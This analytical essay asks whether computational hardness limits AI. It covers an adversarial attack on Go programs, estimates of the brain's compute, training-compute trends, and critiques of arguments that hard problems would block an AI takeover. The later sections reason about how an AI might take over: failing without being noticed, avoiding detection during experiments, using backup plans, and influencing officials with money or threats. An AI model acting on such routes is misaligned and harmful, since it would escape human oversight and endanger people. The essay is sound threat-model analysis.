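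The adversary wins these games by steering them towards rare positions where KataGo's estimates are badly wrong. The complexity of Go doesn't explain the defeats, because human players can see that the ring is in danger. A program that is wrong about one position in a million can seem flawless against ordinary opponents and still lose nearly every game to someone who knows how to reach such a position.

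In this respect the adversary resembles the opponent in Legg's proof, which uses a copy of the predictor to find a sequence it fails to predict. Wang and colleagues needed a great many practice games against KataGo to find the trick, but it also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. An attacker may therefore need access only to a similar system.

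## What brains and trained models show about the compute required

The human brain is the only system known to be competent across most human tasks. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and learns most of what it will ever know in a few decades. Any claimed proof that general intelligence needs more resources than this either contains a mistake or defines general intelligence in a way that excludes people.

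By the same reasoning, any working system has enough resources for what it does, so the minimum can't be higher, though it may be much lower. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares this to planning a bridge when only one like it exists. If the existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If the existing bridge is steel, the builder first has to work out how many bricks would do the same job.

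Like the steel bridge, the brain doesn't work by doing arithmetic on stored numbers. To compare it with a computer, we need to estimate how many FLOP (arithmetic operations on real numbers) per second would be enough to do what it does. We also have to assume, as Carlsmith does at the outset, that a computer can perform the brain's tasks at all.

### How many operations match a brain

Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts for the full study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He gives most weight to a method that counts signals between neurons, which communicate by electrical spikes that pass to other neurons at junctions called synapses.

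| Quantity | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes arriving at synapses per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP to model the effect of each arrival | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each, which gives the same range. He expects the compute needed for learning to fall within that range too. The brain also signals in other ways, such as through chemicals that diffuse between cells, but most of these are slower or less precise than spikes, so he doubts they add much to the total.

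A second method starts from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a billion calculations per second could replace the retina, assuming the retina only detects edges and motion. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether we compare mass, neurons or something else, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Scaling up from more recent neural networks that predict the retina's output gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives these figures less weight, partly because the retina does more than Moravec assumed and partly because the networks may use far more arithmetic than the job requires.

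A third method uses Landauer's principle, a physical limit under which erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain's 20 watts therefore allow at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks the compute required is unlikely to exceed the limit it suggests.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10 per cent. These are one person's judgements about an unsettled science. For example, biologists have had a map of the connections between a small worm's 302 neurons since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of conditions. Carlsmith also warns that the experts he interviewed may have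 been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

Even if the brain performs 10²¹ FLOP/s, that is far too little for exhaustive search over hundreds of variables, so people must think in some other way.

### One lifetime or all of evolution

The compute needed to run a mind is separate from the compute needed to produce one. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives a total of about 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

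The lifetime figure measures the computation a person needs to learn from experience, starting with a newborn's brain. Evolution produced that brain's structure and way of learning over hundreds of millions of years. An engineer who has to discover an equally good starting point may need much more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, also estimates the compute required for evolution's search. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, she assumes that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time, and that on average each had about as much computing power as a nematode worm. At roughly 10⁴ FLOP/s each, over about 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

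Performing 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million on a modern AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and rents for $2 an hour. At the same price, 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 17 orders of magnitude more, would cost about a billion times the world's annual economic output.

The evolution figure of 10⁴¹ isn't a lower bound on the computation needed to find a mind's design, because engineers can search more efficiently. An animal's whole life gives natural selection little more information than its number of offspring, whereas gradient descent calculates how to adjust every parameter after each batch of examples. The figure isn't a secure upper bound either, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, which could be larger than the computation in their nervous systems.

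Cotra tried to forecast transformative AI, which she defines as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She considered six ways to estimate the compute needed to train it with 2020 methods.

| Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
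| A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network, feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, feedback over months or years | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six are much too low. Cotra raised the lifetime figure from 10²⁴ FLOP because she expected engineers' first designs to be less efficient than the brain, and because AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had already used about 10²³ FLOP without having a transformative effect.

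For the brain-sized networks, the main uncertainty is how long the learner must wait to find out whether a change improved its behaviour. Someone learning to type gets feedback from each keystroke, but someone learning to run a company may wait years for it. Cotra assumed the required computation grows in proportion to this delay, so moving from seconds to years multiplies it by tens of millions. A learner may need much less computation if most skills picked up over minutes also work over months.

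These are forecasts for particular methods. None of the six shows that training must cost at least a certain amount.

### Could a mind's design be too hard to find?

A mind might take little computation to run and still be almost impossible to discover, just as a password is quick to type but slow to guess. In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on LessWrong, Vanessa Kosoy argues that this is a serious possibility. She treats designing an intelligent program as the optimisation problem of finding a program that scores as high as possible on some measure of intelligence. She conjectures that the time needed to solve this problem grows exponentially with the program's length.

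Evolution did find such a program, with limited resources. Kosoy suggests that it was lucky, and that this shouldn't surprise us. In an infinite universe, even an extremely unlikely event happens somewhere, and intelligent observers exist only where it happened, so all of them will find that evolution succeeded on their planet, however bad the odds were. If the chance of success was one in 10³⁰, for example, the 10⁴¹ FLOP used on Earth would understate the expected compute needed to repeat the search by a factor of 10³⁰.

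She divides human intelligence into an easy part and a hard part to account for how quickly it developed. In her account, the hard part arose by luck in an ancestor resembling a chimpanzee, and natural selection then quickly improved the easy part. She concludes that engineers would have to copy the hard part from the brain because they couldn't invent it.

The conjecture differs from the Ingenia theorem in that Kosoy doesn't claim to have proved it. But both concern the difficulty of finding a program, so Carlsmith's estimates of the compute needed to run one aren't evidence against either. Commenters on her post raised several better objections to the conjecture.

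One commenter said that a problem can take exponential time in general and still be manageable at the size that matters. Kosoy agreed that human-level AI might be feasible even if her conjecture is true. Another commenter pointed out that dolphins, octopuses and some birds are fairly intelligent. This is good evidence that evolution can reach that level without extraordinary luck. Observers like us could have existed even if octopuses had never become intelligent, so selection effects can't explain octopus intelligence. The step from there to human abilities could still have been a fluke.

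A third objection was that computers could beat people at chess while still struggling to recognise objects or move through a forest, which chimpanzees do easily. If the step from chimpanzee to human were the hard one, programs should have matched chimpanzees first. Their failure to do so suggests that much of the difficulty lies in abilities that evolved long before humans.

Kosoy added a note to the post calling her treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified", after a commenter referred her to a paper on the subject by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. She still thought a better analysis would support her conclusion.

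Language models begin as networks with random parameters, and training turns them into programs that can write essays and software. But they learn from text that people wrote, so human brains had already done part of the work. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Jacob Cannell describes this training as partially copying human minds through their outputs. If he is right, the success of language models is compatible with Kosoy's claim that inventing a mind from nothing is intractable, but the claim matters much less for how much compute AI will need, because developers can start from human text.

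### Can a brain fit on one chip?

In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes expects researchers to eventually discover a way of learning closer to the brain's. He thinks a system using it might match a person with about one chip, even while it keeps learning. This is plausible in terms of raw processing speed, since a leading AI chip of the mid-2020s can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

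But a computer also has to store data and move it to where it does the arithmetic. Carlsmith's estimates assume enough memory and bandwidth (the rate at which data moves), which he warns a real computer would have to provide. If each synapse takes one byte, the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory holds less than a thousandth of even the lower figure.

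Cannell makes a similar point about bandwidth. He estimates that a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 years and moves about as many bytes to and from memory, which works out to 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ bytes per second. Graphics chips, by contrast, can perform 100 to 1,000 operations for every byte they can move. Matching the brain's memory traffic would take roughly 30 to 3,000 chips that each move about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second.

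The gap matters less for a system that doesn't copy the brain's structure. A computer can read a set of parameters once and apply it to hundreds of conversations at the same time, so each conversation accounts for a small share of the memory traffic. An artificial network might also need far fewer stored numbers than the brain has synapses, but nobody knows how many fewer, so Byrnes's single-chip estimate is a guess about an undiscovered method. The brain shows that some physical device with its power consumption is enough, but it doesn't show that today's chips are enough.

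If one chip is not enough, developers can use more. Commenters replied to Cannell that a skull limits the size of a brain, but nothing similar limits a data centre. One suggested that an AI could build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell doesn't dispute that AI could outperform people. He argues that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency, which affects how much energy an AI would use per unit of thought. A developer willing to pay for the energy can still use a less efficient machine.

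### What trained models have used

Training computation has grown from less than a human lifetime's worth to hundreds of lifetimes' worth. The PaLM figure below comes from Epoch AI's summary, and the GPT-3 figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review of Cotra's forecast. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are later estimates by Epoch's researchers, because the developers did not publish the totals.

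| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Compared with a lifetime of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | about 10²³ | a tenth |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 times |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times |

Leading developers rarely publish these totals, so the computation behind the strongest models of 2026 is less certain.

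METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon by finding how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is about the longest METR's tasks can measure reliably. Most of these tasks involve software, and a model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the 16-hour tasks, so the measure doesn't establish general intelligence. But when a model completes a task, it shows that the task requires no more computation than the model used.

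The models and human brains divide their computation differently between size and experience. Cannell estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about ten billion tokens in a lifetime, and that GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand times as many. With the same amount of computation, a developer could train a network the size of a brain on one lifetime of experience, or a network a hundredth of that size on much more. He thinks the smaller network ends up with more knowledge than any person but is worse than an expert at reasoning through unfamiliar problems.

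Grok 4's total reflects how one company chose to train one model. Later developers may reach the same level with less computation, so the total doesn't show that a machine needs at least 500 lifetimes of computation to get there.

### How fast the same result gets cheaper

Researchers measure this kind of progress by how much less computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that matching the image classifier AlexNet took 44 times less training computation in 2019 than in 2012. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year.

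Cotra made this study her main source on efficiency. She expected efficiency to improve more slowly for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't measure and directly improve something that didn't exist yet. According to a review in Astral Codex Ten, she assumed it would improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch's later data show a factor of about 3. Apparent progress can also vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, according to the same review. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so few large efficiency gains remained there, whereas researchers were still finding large gains for the most advanced models.

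Other estimates put the improvement higher, at about 6 times a year. Estimates based on the least computation needed to match a particular level of ability, counting models that learn from stronger ones, range from 16 to 60 times.

| Improvement per year | Time for the computation required to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

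Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Catching up with an existing model is easier than building the first one, since developers know it can be done and can often train on its answers. The highest rates are therefore a poor guide to how quickly the resources needed to build frontier models are falling.

Even at the lowest rate in the table, combined with growth in the computation actually used, the efficiency-adjusted resources behind the largest models grow by a factor of about 10.7 a year. Astral Codex Ten reports that earlier forecasts had assumed a factor of about 3.6. Over six years, the first rate gives growth of about 1.5 million times and the second about 2,200 times. Cotra had put the most likely date for transformative AI around 2050. Astral Codex Ten considers that date about twenty years off and attributes most of the error to the efficiency estimate.

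Improvement can't continue at rates like these forever, and if there is a lower bound on training computation, progress will slow as methods approach it. Nobody has found signs of such a bound, and the speed of past improvement suggests methods were far from it.

### How steeply costs rise at the frontier

Matching an old model takes less computation over time, but beating the best model by scale alone requires a steep increase. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that a language model's loss (its average error in predicting text) falls roughly as C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used in training. Halving the loss therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation, and even a 10 per cent reduction takes about eight times as much.

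In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that these curves show how little accuracy improves with each increase in computation, although people in the field often cite their smoothness as good news for scaling. Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi go further in *The wall confronting large language models* (2025). They argue that the exponents are so small that making language models reliable enough for scientific work would take an unreasonable amount of computation.

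The figure of a million depends on which curve we use. No model can predict text perfectly, because a writer often has several equally good ways to continue, but the 2020 curve allows the loss to fall to zero. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a curve that separates the unavoidable part of the loss from the rest. In their fit, the part that training can remove falls roughly as C^(−0.15), so halving that part takes about 90 times as much computation. This is still a large increase, but it is about ten thousand times smaller than the first curve implies.

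Neither curve shows exponential growth. With an exponent of 0.05, the computation required grows as the 20th power of 1 divided by the loss, which is polynomial but prohibitive in practice. The curves describe particular methods, so they aren't lower bounds on the computation required.

Better methods and cheaper chips reduce the cost of moving along the curve. If efficiency-adjusted computation keeps growing 10.7 times a year, it will increase a millionfold in about six years. Efficiency gains alone, at 3 times a year, would take nearly 13 years to produce the same increase.

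A small change in loss can also make a large difference to what a model can do. If a model makes independent errors at each step of a task, halving its error rate doubles the number of steps it can complete with the same chance of success. A system can also reduce errors without improving the underlying model. For example, researchers used voting to complete a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi. This weakens Coveney and Succi's argument, because scientific work needs reliable results from the whole system, including its checks, not from each prediction.

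Developers have also stopped relying mainly on text prediction. Since 2024, they have trained models to reason at length by rewarding correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and they let models use more computation on each answer. Astral Codex Ten notes that METR's time horizons began to rise faster at about that time. The curves for text prediction don't measure these gains. But reasoning at length moves some of the computation from training to use, and the new methods may also require steeply increasing computation for further gains.

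Money may limit scaling before any mathematical bound does. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that no one would spend more than 1 per cent of the largest national economy on a training run. For the United States, that is about 300 billion dollars, which would buy roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the rental price used earlier. This is more than Cotra's adjusted lifetime estimate but far less than most of her other estimates. If those higher estimates are closer to the truth, developers will need better methods or cheaper chips as well as larger budgets.

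## Whether hard problems would prevent an AI takeover

A machine that thinks as well as a person might still fail to take over if people opposed it. Nobody has stated AI takeover as a formal problem, so nobody has a lower bound on the computation it requires. Critics instead argue indirectly that the tasks involved in a takeover, such as planning, predicting people and inventing technology, are so hard that even a very capable AI would do them only slightly better than people.

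### From hard problems to weak agents

Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* that plenty of work will stay out of machines' reach. He pointed out that some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers, and that intelligence covers a huge range of tasks that vary widely in difficulty. The novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, applied similar reasoning to an AI that tries to improve itself.

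The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, spells out the steps that such arguments leave implicit. Without the intermediate conclusions, they are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
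4. Solving slightly larger problems earns only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. If each AI has only small long-term consequences, so do all AIs together.

If all six premises are true, AI can have only small long-term effects. Gwern accepts the logic but disputes the premises. Refuting one of them would defeat the argument, though it wouldn't show that an AI could take over.

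### Naam's arithmetic

Naam argues against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself and leaves people far behind within moments. He starts with chemists, who have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s but still find molecules hard to simulate, because the running time of even the fastest approximate methods grows as the square of the problem's size. He supposes that the work of designing a mind grows the same way, so a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work to design.

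Suppose a team with intelligence 1 builds an AI with intelligence 2, which can do twice as much design work as the team in the same time. Under the quadratic assumption, twice the work produces a design √2 times as good as the team's, so the AI builds a mind of intelligence 2.8, 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. The next two gains are 19 per cent and 9 per cent, and intelligence levels off at 4, double that of the first AI.

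In an earlier version of the post, which Gwern quotes, Naam had the AI design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, with an intelligence of about 1.4. Naam got this figure by dividing by √2 instead of multiplying. Gwern points out that an AI could always do better by copying itself.

Gwern's main objection also applies to the corrected version. The model assumes that every generation has the same computing resources, but an AI could use more to design a better successor. It also assumes that every generation designs its successor from scratch. An AI could instead start from its own design and do only the extra work, which is the difference between the two values of N². The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

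| Designer's product | Fixed resources, designing from nothing | Fixed resources, building on the last design | Resources double each time, designing from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Third AI | 3.4 | 4.4 | 8 |
| Fourth AI | 3.7 | 5.7 | 16 |
| Long run | Levels off at 4 | Gains about 1.5 each time | Doubles each time |

The same quadratic difficulty can therefore produce a ceiling, steady growth or exponential growth. The last column does not show a hard takeoff either, unless the AI can double its hardware very quickly by buying, building or stealing computers.

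*The AI explosion might never happen*, a post on LessWrong, describes a more recent form of the question, in which hardware stays fixed and only software improves. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which produces better software. The doublings in software efficiency speed up for a while if each doubling of total research effort yields more than one of them, and slow down if it yields less than one. Naam's assumption corresponds to half a doubling. The true number depends on the nature of AI research, and complexity theory doesn't determine it.

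In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) gives reasons to expect progress to slow. Between 1971 and 2014, the research productivity behind faster computer chips fell 18-fold, and companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. He also warns of bottlenecks. If an AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster.

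The novelist William Hertling (2014) replies to Naam in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* but agrees with him about hard takeoff, because improvements need testing. If an AI had 1,000 ideas to try one after another, and each took ten hours of training and two hours of tests, it would need 1.4 years. An AI that needs 10,000 computers just to run can't easily test many ideas at once.

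Hard problems don't make a takeover impossible, because a takeover doesn't require endless improvement. According to Gwern, the important question is whether improvement stops above the human level. In Naam's example, it stops at four times the intelligence of the entire team that built the first AI. Naam's better defence is that the first AI won't start at level 2. He expects it to be less capable than the combined tens or hundreds of thousands of people who contribute to the machine and its chips.

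Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to reach than recent models suggest. But it argues that even a temporary speed-up could be very dangerous, because AI capabilities might outpace safety research and society's ability to respond.

### Competing with imperfect methods

An AI competing with people doesn't have to solve hard problems in general. Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Aaronson on whether robots could defeat humanity if P and NP differ. Aaronson answers that they wouldn't need a fast method for every NP problem. They would only need to be smarter than us and have better heuristics (imperfect rules of thumb) than evolution gave us. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson also describes human mathematics as a hit-or-miss business that relies on such heuristics.

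Hard problems limit humans as well as AIs. If neither an AI nor a general can calculate the best way to deploy an army, the one with the better approximate plan still has an advantage. Myhrvold mentions chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes, though both are hard in the formal sense he relies on.

Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that naturally occurring hard problems will limit any AI, just as they limit us. His examples are finding the shortest round trip, satisfiability and packing a bag with the most valuable items, but programs routinely solve large practical cases of all three. He also suggests that engineers could build barriers around AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do against eavesdroppers. This is more promising, because a designer can choose a problem without useful regularities and ensure that an attacker must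 solve it to get past the barrier, whereas an AI that meets a hard problem in the world can often choose a different plan.

A complexity theorist who discussed Gwern's essay with him online agreed that hard problems wouldn't stop an AI from killing everyone, but thought Gwern underestimated their importance. The theorist argued that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, and that an AI might never predict, for example, how the world will respond to its political manoeuvres. The theorist also thought that designing minds might be so hard that an AI with far more computing power than its makers would need a century to double its own abilities, and concluded that we shouldn't imagine a superintelligent AI as all-powerful.

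That seems right, but an AI could defeat us while being far from all-powerful. In the same exchange, Gwern noted that saying hard problems are hard for people too doesn't fully answer Naam, because AI and people could still be about equally powerful. Whether hard problems would prevent a takeover depends on how far ahead of people a better problem-solver can get.

### How much further a better solver gets

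Extra computation helps much more with some problems than with others. The table shows what an agent gains from a million times as much.

| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Largest problem the agent can now solve |
|---|---|
| n | A million times larger |
| n² | 1,000 times larger |
| n³ | 100 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 20 items larger |

Gwern argues that better code and specialised hardware can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude, enough to handle problems several times as large. This is true in the first three rows. In the last row, an agent that could search every setting of 50 switches can search every setting of 70 with the speedup, so the premise that the best agent gets only slightly further is roughly correct for exhaustive search.

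The premise fails when one agent has a better method. Trying every answer to a large parity problem can take trillions of years, while Gaussian elimination solves it in about a millisecond. The gap between agents can be enormous whenever a problem has a regularity that only one of them notices. Complexity theory limits this gap only for problems without such a regularity, and we usually don't know which problems those are.

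### What a small advantage is worth

In a contest, even a slight advantage can decide the outcome. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose chess rating peaked at 2882, with Komodo, a program rated 3358 in 2016. The difference gives Komodo an expected score of about 94 per cent per game. If we ignore draws and treat this as its chance of winning, Komodo would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Much smaller advantages also become decisive over enough rounds:

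| Chance of winning each round | Best of 5 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 98% | Over 99.99% |

Thorstad's evidence for diminishing returns includes a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. He infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Weather prediction has no opponent, so its linear gains can't be reinterpreted this way.

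Returns to intelligence can also vary with the starting point, so they may be neither always small nor always large. A comment on the LessWrong post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* suggests that the chance of succeeding at a task follows an S-shaped curve as computation grows tenfold at a time. For example, if each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of success by ten, an agent that starts with a 1 per cent chance goes to 9, 50, 91 and then 99 per cent. The two middle increases together add about 80 percentage points, and the last adds only 8.

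Repetition helps the stronger side in chess because it can keep playing after a loss. An AI that people would shut down after its first failure has to succeed every time. If each step of its plan has a 94 per cent chance of working, its chance of completing the plan is 73 per cent for five steps, 29 per cent for 20 and 5 per cent for 50. But if it can fail without anyone noticing and needs only one success, even a 1 per cent chance per attempt gives it a 99 per cent chance of succeeding within about 460 independent attempts. The value of a small advantage therefore depends heavily on whether defenders can detect failures and act on them.

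Gwern also objects that small gains can compound, as an investor's do. This is true, but compounding can be slow. An investor who earns 8 per cent a year needs about 75 years to have twice as much as a rival who started with the same sum and earns 7 per cent. By contrast, an advantage that grew by 1 per cent a day would multiply almost 38 times in a year. The premise that small advantages have small long-term consequences is false in general, but predicting the consequences requires knowing how quickly an AI could reinvest its gains.

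### Planning with hidden information

Critics have better arguments for limits than the fact that some problems are NP-hard. One is about planning when important facts are hidden, as they would be for an AI that doesn't know what its opponents have noticed.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning under partial information is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as deciding who can force a win in a board game of limited length. In their setting, the planner's actions and chance determine how a system moves between states. The planner's observations don't fully identify the current state. The task is to decide whether any plan is certain to avoid all penalties over a given number of steps.

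The proof is based on a game with switches and rules. One rule is picked at random from a list, and the planner doesn't learn which. The planner then takes turns with a random process to set the switches, and sees each setting. The planner is penalized if the final settings break the hidden rule. Since it doesn't know which rule was picked, it can be certain of avoiding the penalty only if it has a strategy that obeys every rule, however the random switches are set. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-hard problem.

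The problem is hard when the planner must be certain of avoiding the penalty. If each rule involves three different switches and the switches outside the planner's control are set by coin toss, a planner who also tosses coins avoids the penalty seven times out of eight. Accepting some risk doesn't always make planning easier, because researchers have shown that for other constructed problems even a nearly optimal plan is hard to find.

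A complete plan also has to cover every sequence of observations, and with two possible observations a day, there are about a billion sequences in 30 days. People handle this by planning for the most likely cases and revising as they learn more, and an AI can do the same. In 2017, a program called Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker, where players can't see each other's cards, without a perfect strategy. The theorem involves no comparison between planners, so it doesn't rule out an AI planning better than the people opposing it.

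### Chaos and the cost of prediction

Chaos limits prediction, and this limit doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts used pinball to illustrate this in a 2023 essay.

Suppose each bounce off a round bumper multiplies an error in the ball's position by five. To predict the position to within a centimetre after k bounces, we have to know the starting position to within 5⁻ᵏ centimetres. For four bounces, that is about a sixtieth of a millimetre, and for 12 it is less than the width of an atom. Each additional bounce requires five times the precision, so measuring a million times more precisely lets us predict fewer than nine more bounces.

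A more intelligent predictor can't overcome this difficulty, because the measurements don't contain the information it lacks. The difficulty also affects typical games of pinball, whereas a problem may be NP-hard because of only a few specially constructed cases.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* applies the same reasoning to human affairs. It argues that even an AI a thousand times smarter than us could not predict next week's weather or a politician's next post, so its plans would quickly lose their value. The essay's three-day limit on weather forecasting is too pessimistic, since modern forecasts are useful for about a week. But useful forecasts have lengthened by only about a day per decade despite exponential growth in computing power, which supports the general point.

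The essay then concludes that AI will probably level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who knows everything humans know. This doesn't follow from unpredictability, which limits everyone's forecasts but sets no maximum for other abilities. A commenter on the essay also expects progress to level off, but far above the human level. He notes that neurons fire at most about 100 times a second and that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, limits that computers don't have.

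Unpredictable details don't always matter. A casino can't predict where the ball will land on any one roulette spin, but it can be almost sure of making money over a year. An AI that couldn't predict what any one person would do might still know what would work on most people.

### Tasks that need experiments

Some takeover stories have an AI invent a weapon or a microscopic machine entirely by calculation. This is doubtful because molecules are so hard to simulate. A computer would need 10⁸⁴ numbers to store the full quantum state of 28 electrons on a grid with only ten points in each direction. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

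Physicists therefore use approximations. The running time of one common method grows as the cube of the number of electrons, and that of a more accurate one grows as the fourth power. Suppose a supercomputer takes one minute with the cheaper method and 100 minutes with the more accurate one to simulate 100 electrons:

| Electrons | Cheaper method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
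| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Both running times are polynomial, so these tasks count as tractable, but the larger ones are still out of reach. The more accurate method also makes errors. In tests published in 2006, its result for the band gap of diamond, a basic electrical property of a very simple material, was off by 8 per cent.

An AI that can't calculate whether its design works has to test it. Experiments take time, can go wrong, and require equipment, deliveries and often people. If each experiment has a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, 100 experiments have a 63 per cent chance of doing so. The need to test may be the most useful limit for defenders, because they can watch for the experiments.

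The limit is strongest for plans that depend on an untested invention, and an AI can choose a plan that doesn't. It could use existing weapons or tested software. It could also use learned shortcuts where they exist, as AlphaFold does to predict protein shapes. And it could prepare backups. If each of five steps has a 94 per cent chance of working, giving every step one independent, equally reliable backup raises the chance of completing all five from 73 to 98 per cent. Showing that one plan is too hard to compute therefore doesn't rule out the others.

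### Whether strategy rewards intelligence

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who also worked on the parity experiments, argued in 2022 that an AI wouldn't gain a decisive advantage from long-term strategy. In their view, the benefit of processing more information shrinks as plans get longer, because unpredictable events matter more. They also pointed out that the leaders of companies and countries are usually not the most intelligent people available. They expected people using AI tools for short-term tasks to be able to compete with AI systems that have long-term goals.

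In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly doubted that AI would forecast political events much better than trained people do, because most of the remaining error comes from the unpredictability of the events themselves. They also distinguished intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and argued that society can limit how much power AI systems get.

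The evidence about leaders compares people, whose brains are all of similar size and speed, so it is weak evidence about an opponent far outside that range. Gwern makes this point with neuron counts. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and each additional neuron probably contributed less than the one before, but the consequences for other species were enormous. Neuron counts are a crude measure, since elephants have about three times as many as people. Human dominance also took many thousands of years and depended on knowledge passed between generations. So the comparison shows that diminishing returns are compatible with a huge difference in power, but not that one machine could gain such power quickly.

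Barak and Edelman's expectation also depends on people having AI tools they can trust. If the defenders' best tools are copies of the system that is trying to take over, the defenders may lose that help during the attempt.

### Control instead of prediction

Someone who can influence a system doesn't always need to predict it. Gwern cites an idea that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann, that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

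In the pinball example, predicting 12 bounces to within a centimetre requires measuring the ball's position with more than atomic precision. But a player who could nudge the ball back on course after every bounce would need to know its position only to within two millimetres each time, because the error would grow over only one bounce. Similarly, an AI that couldn't predict an official's decision might be able to change it with money or threats, or wait for the decision and then adapt.

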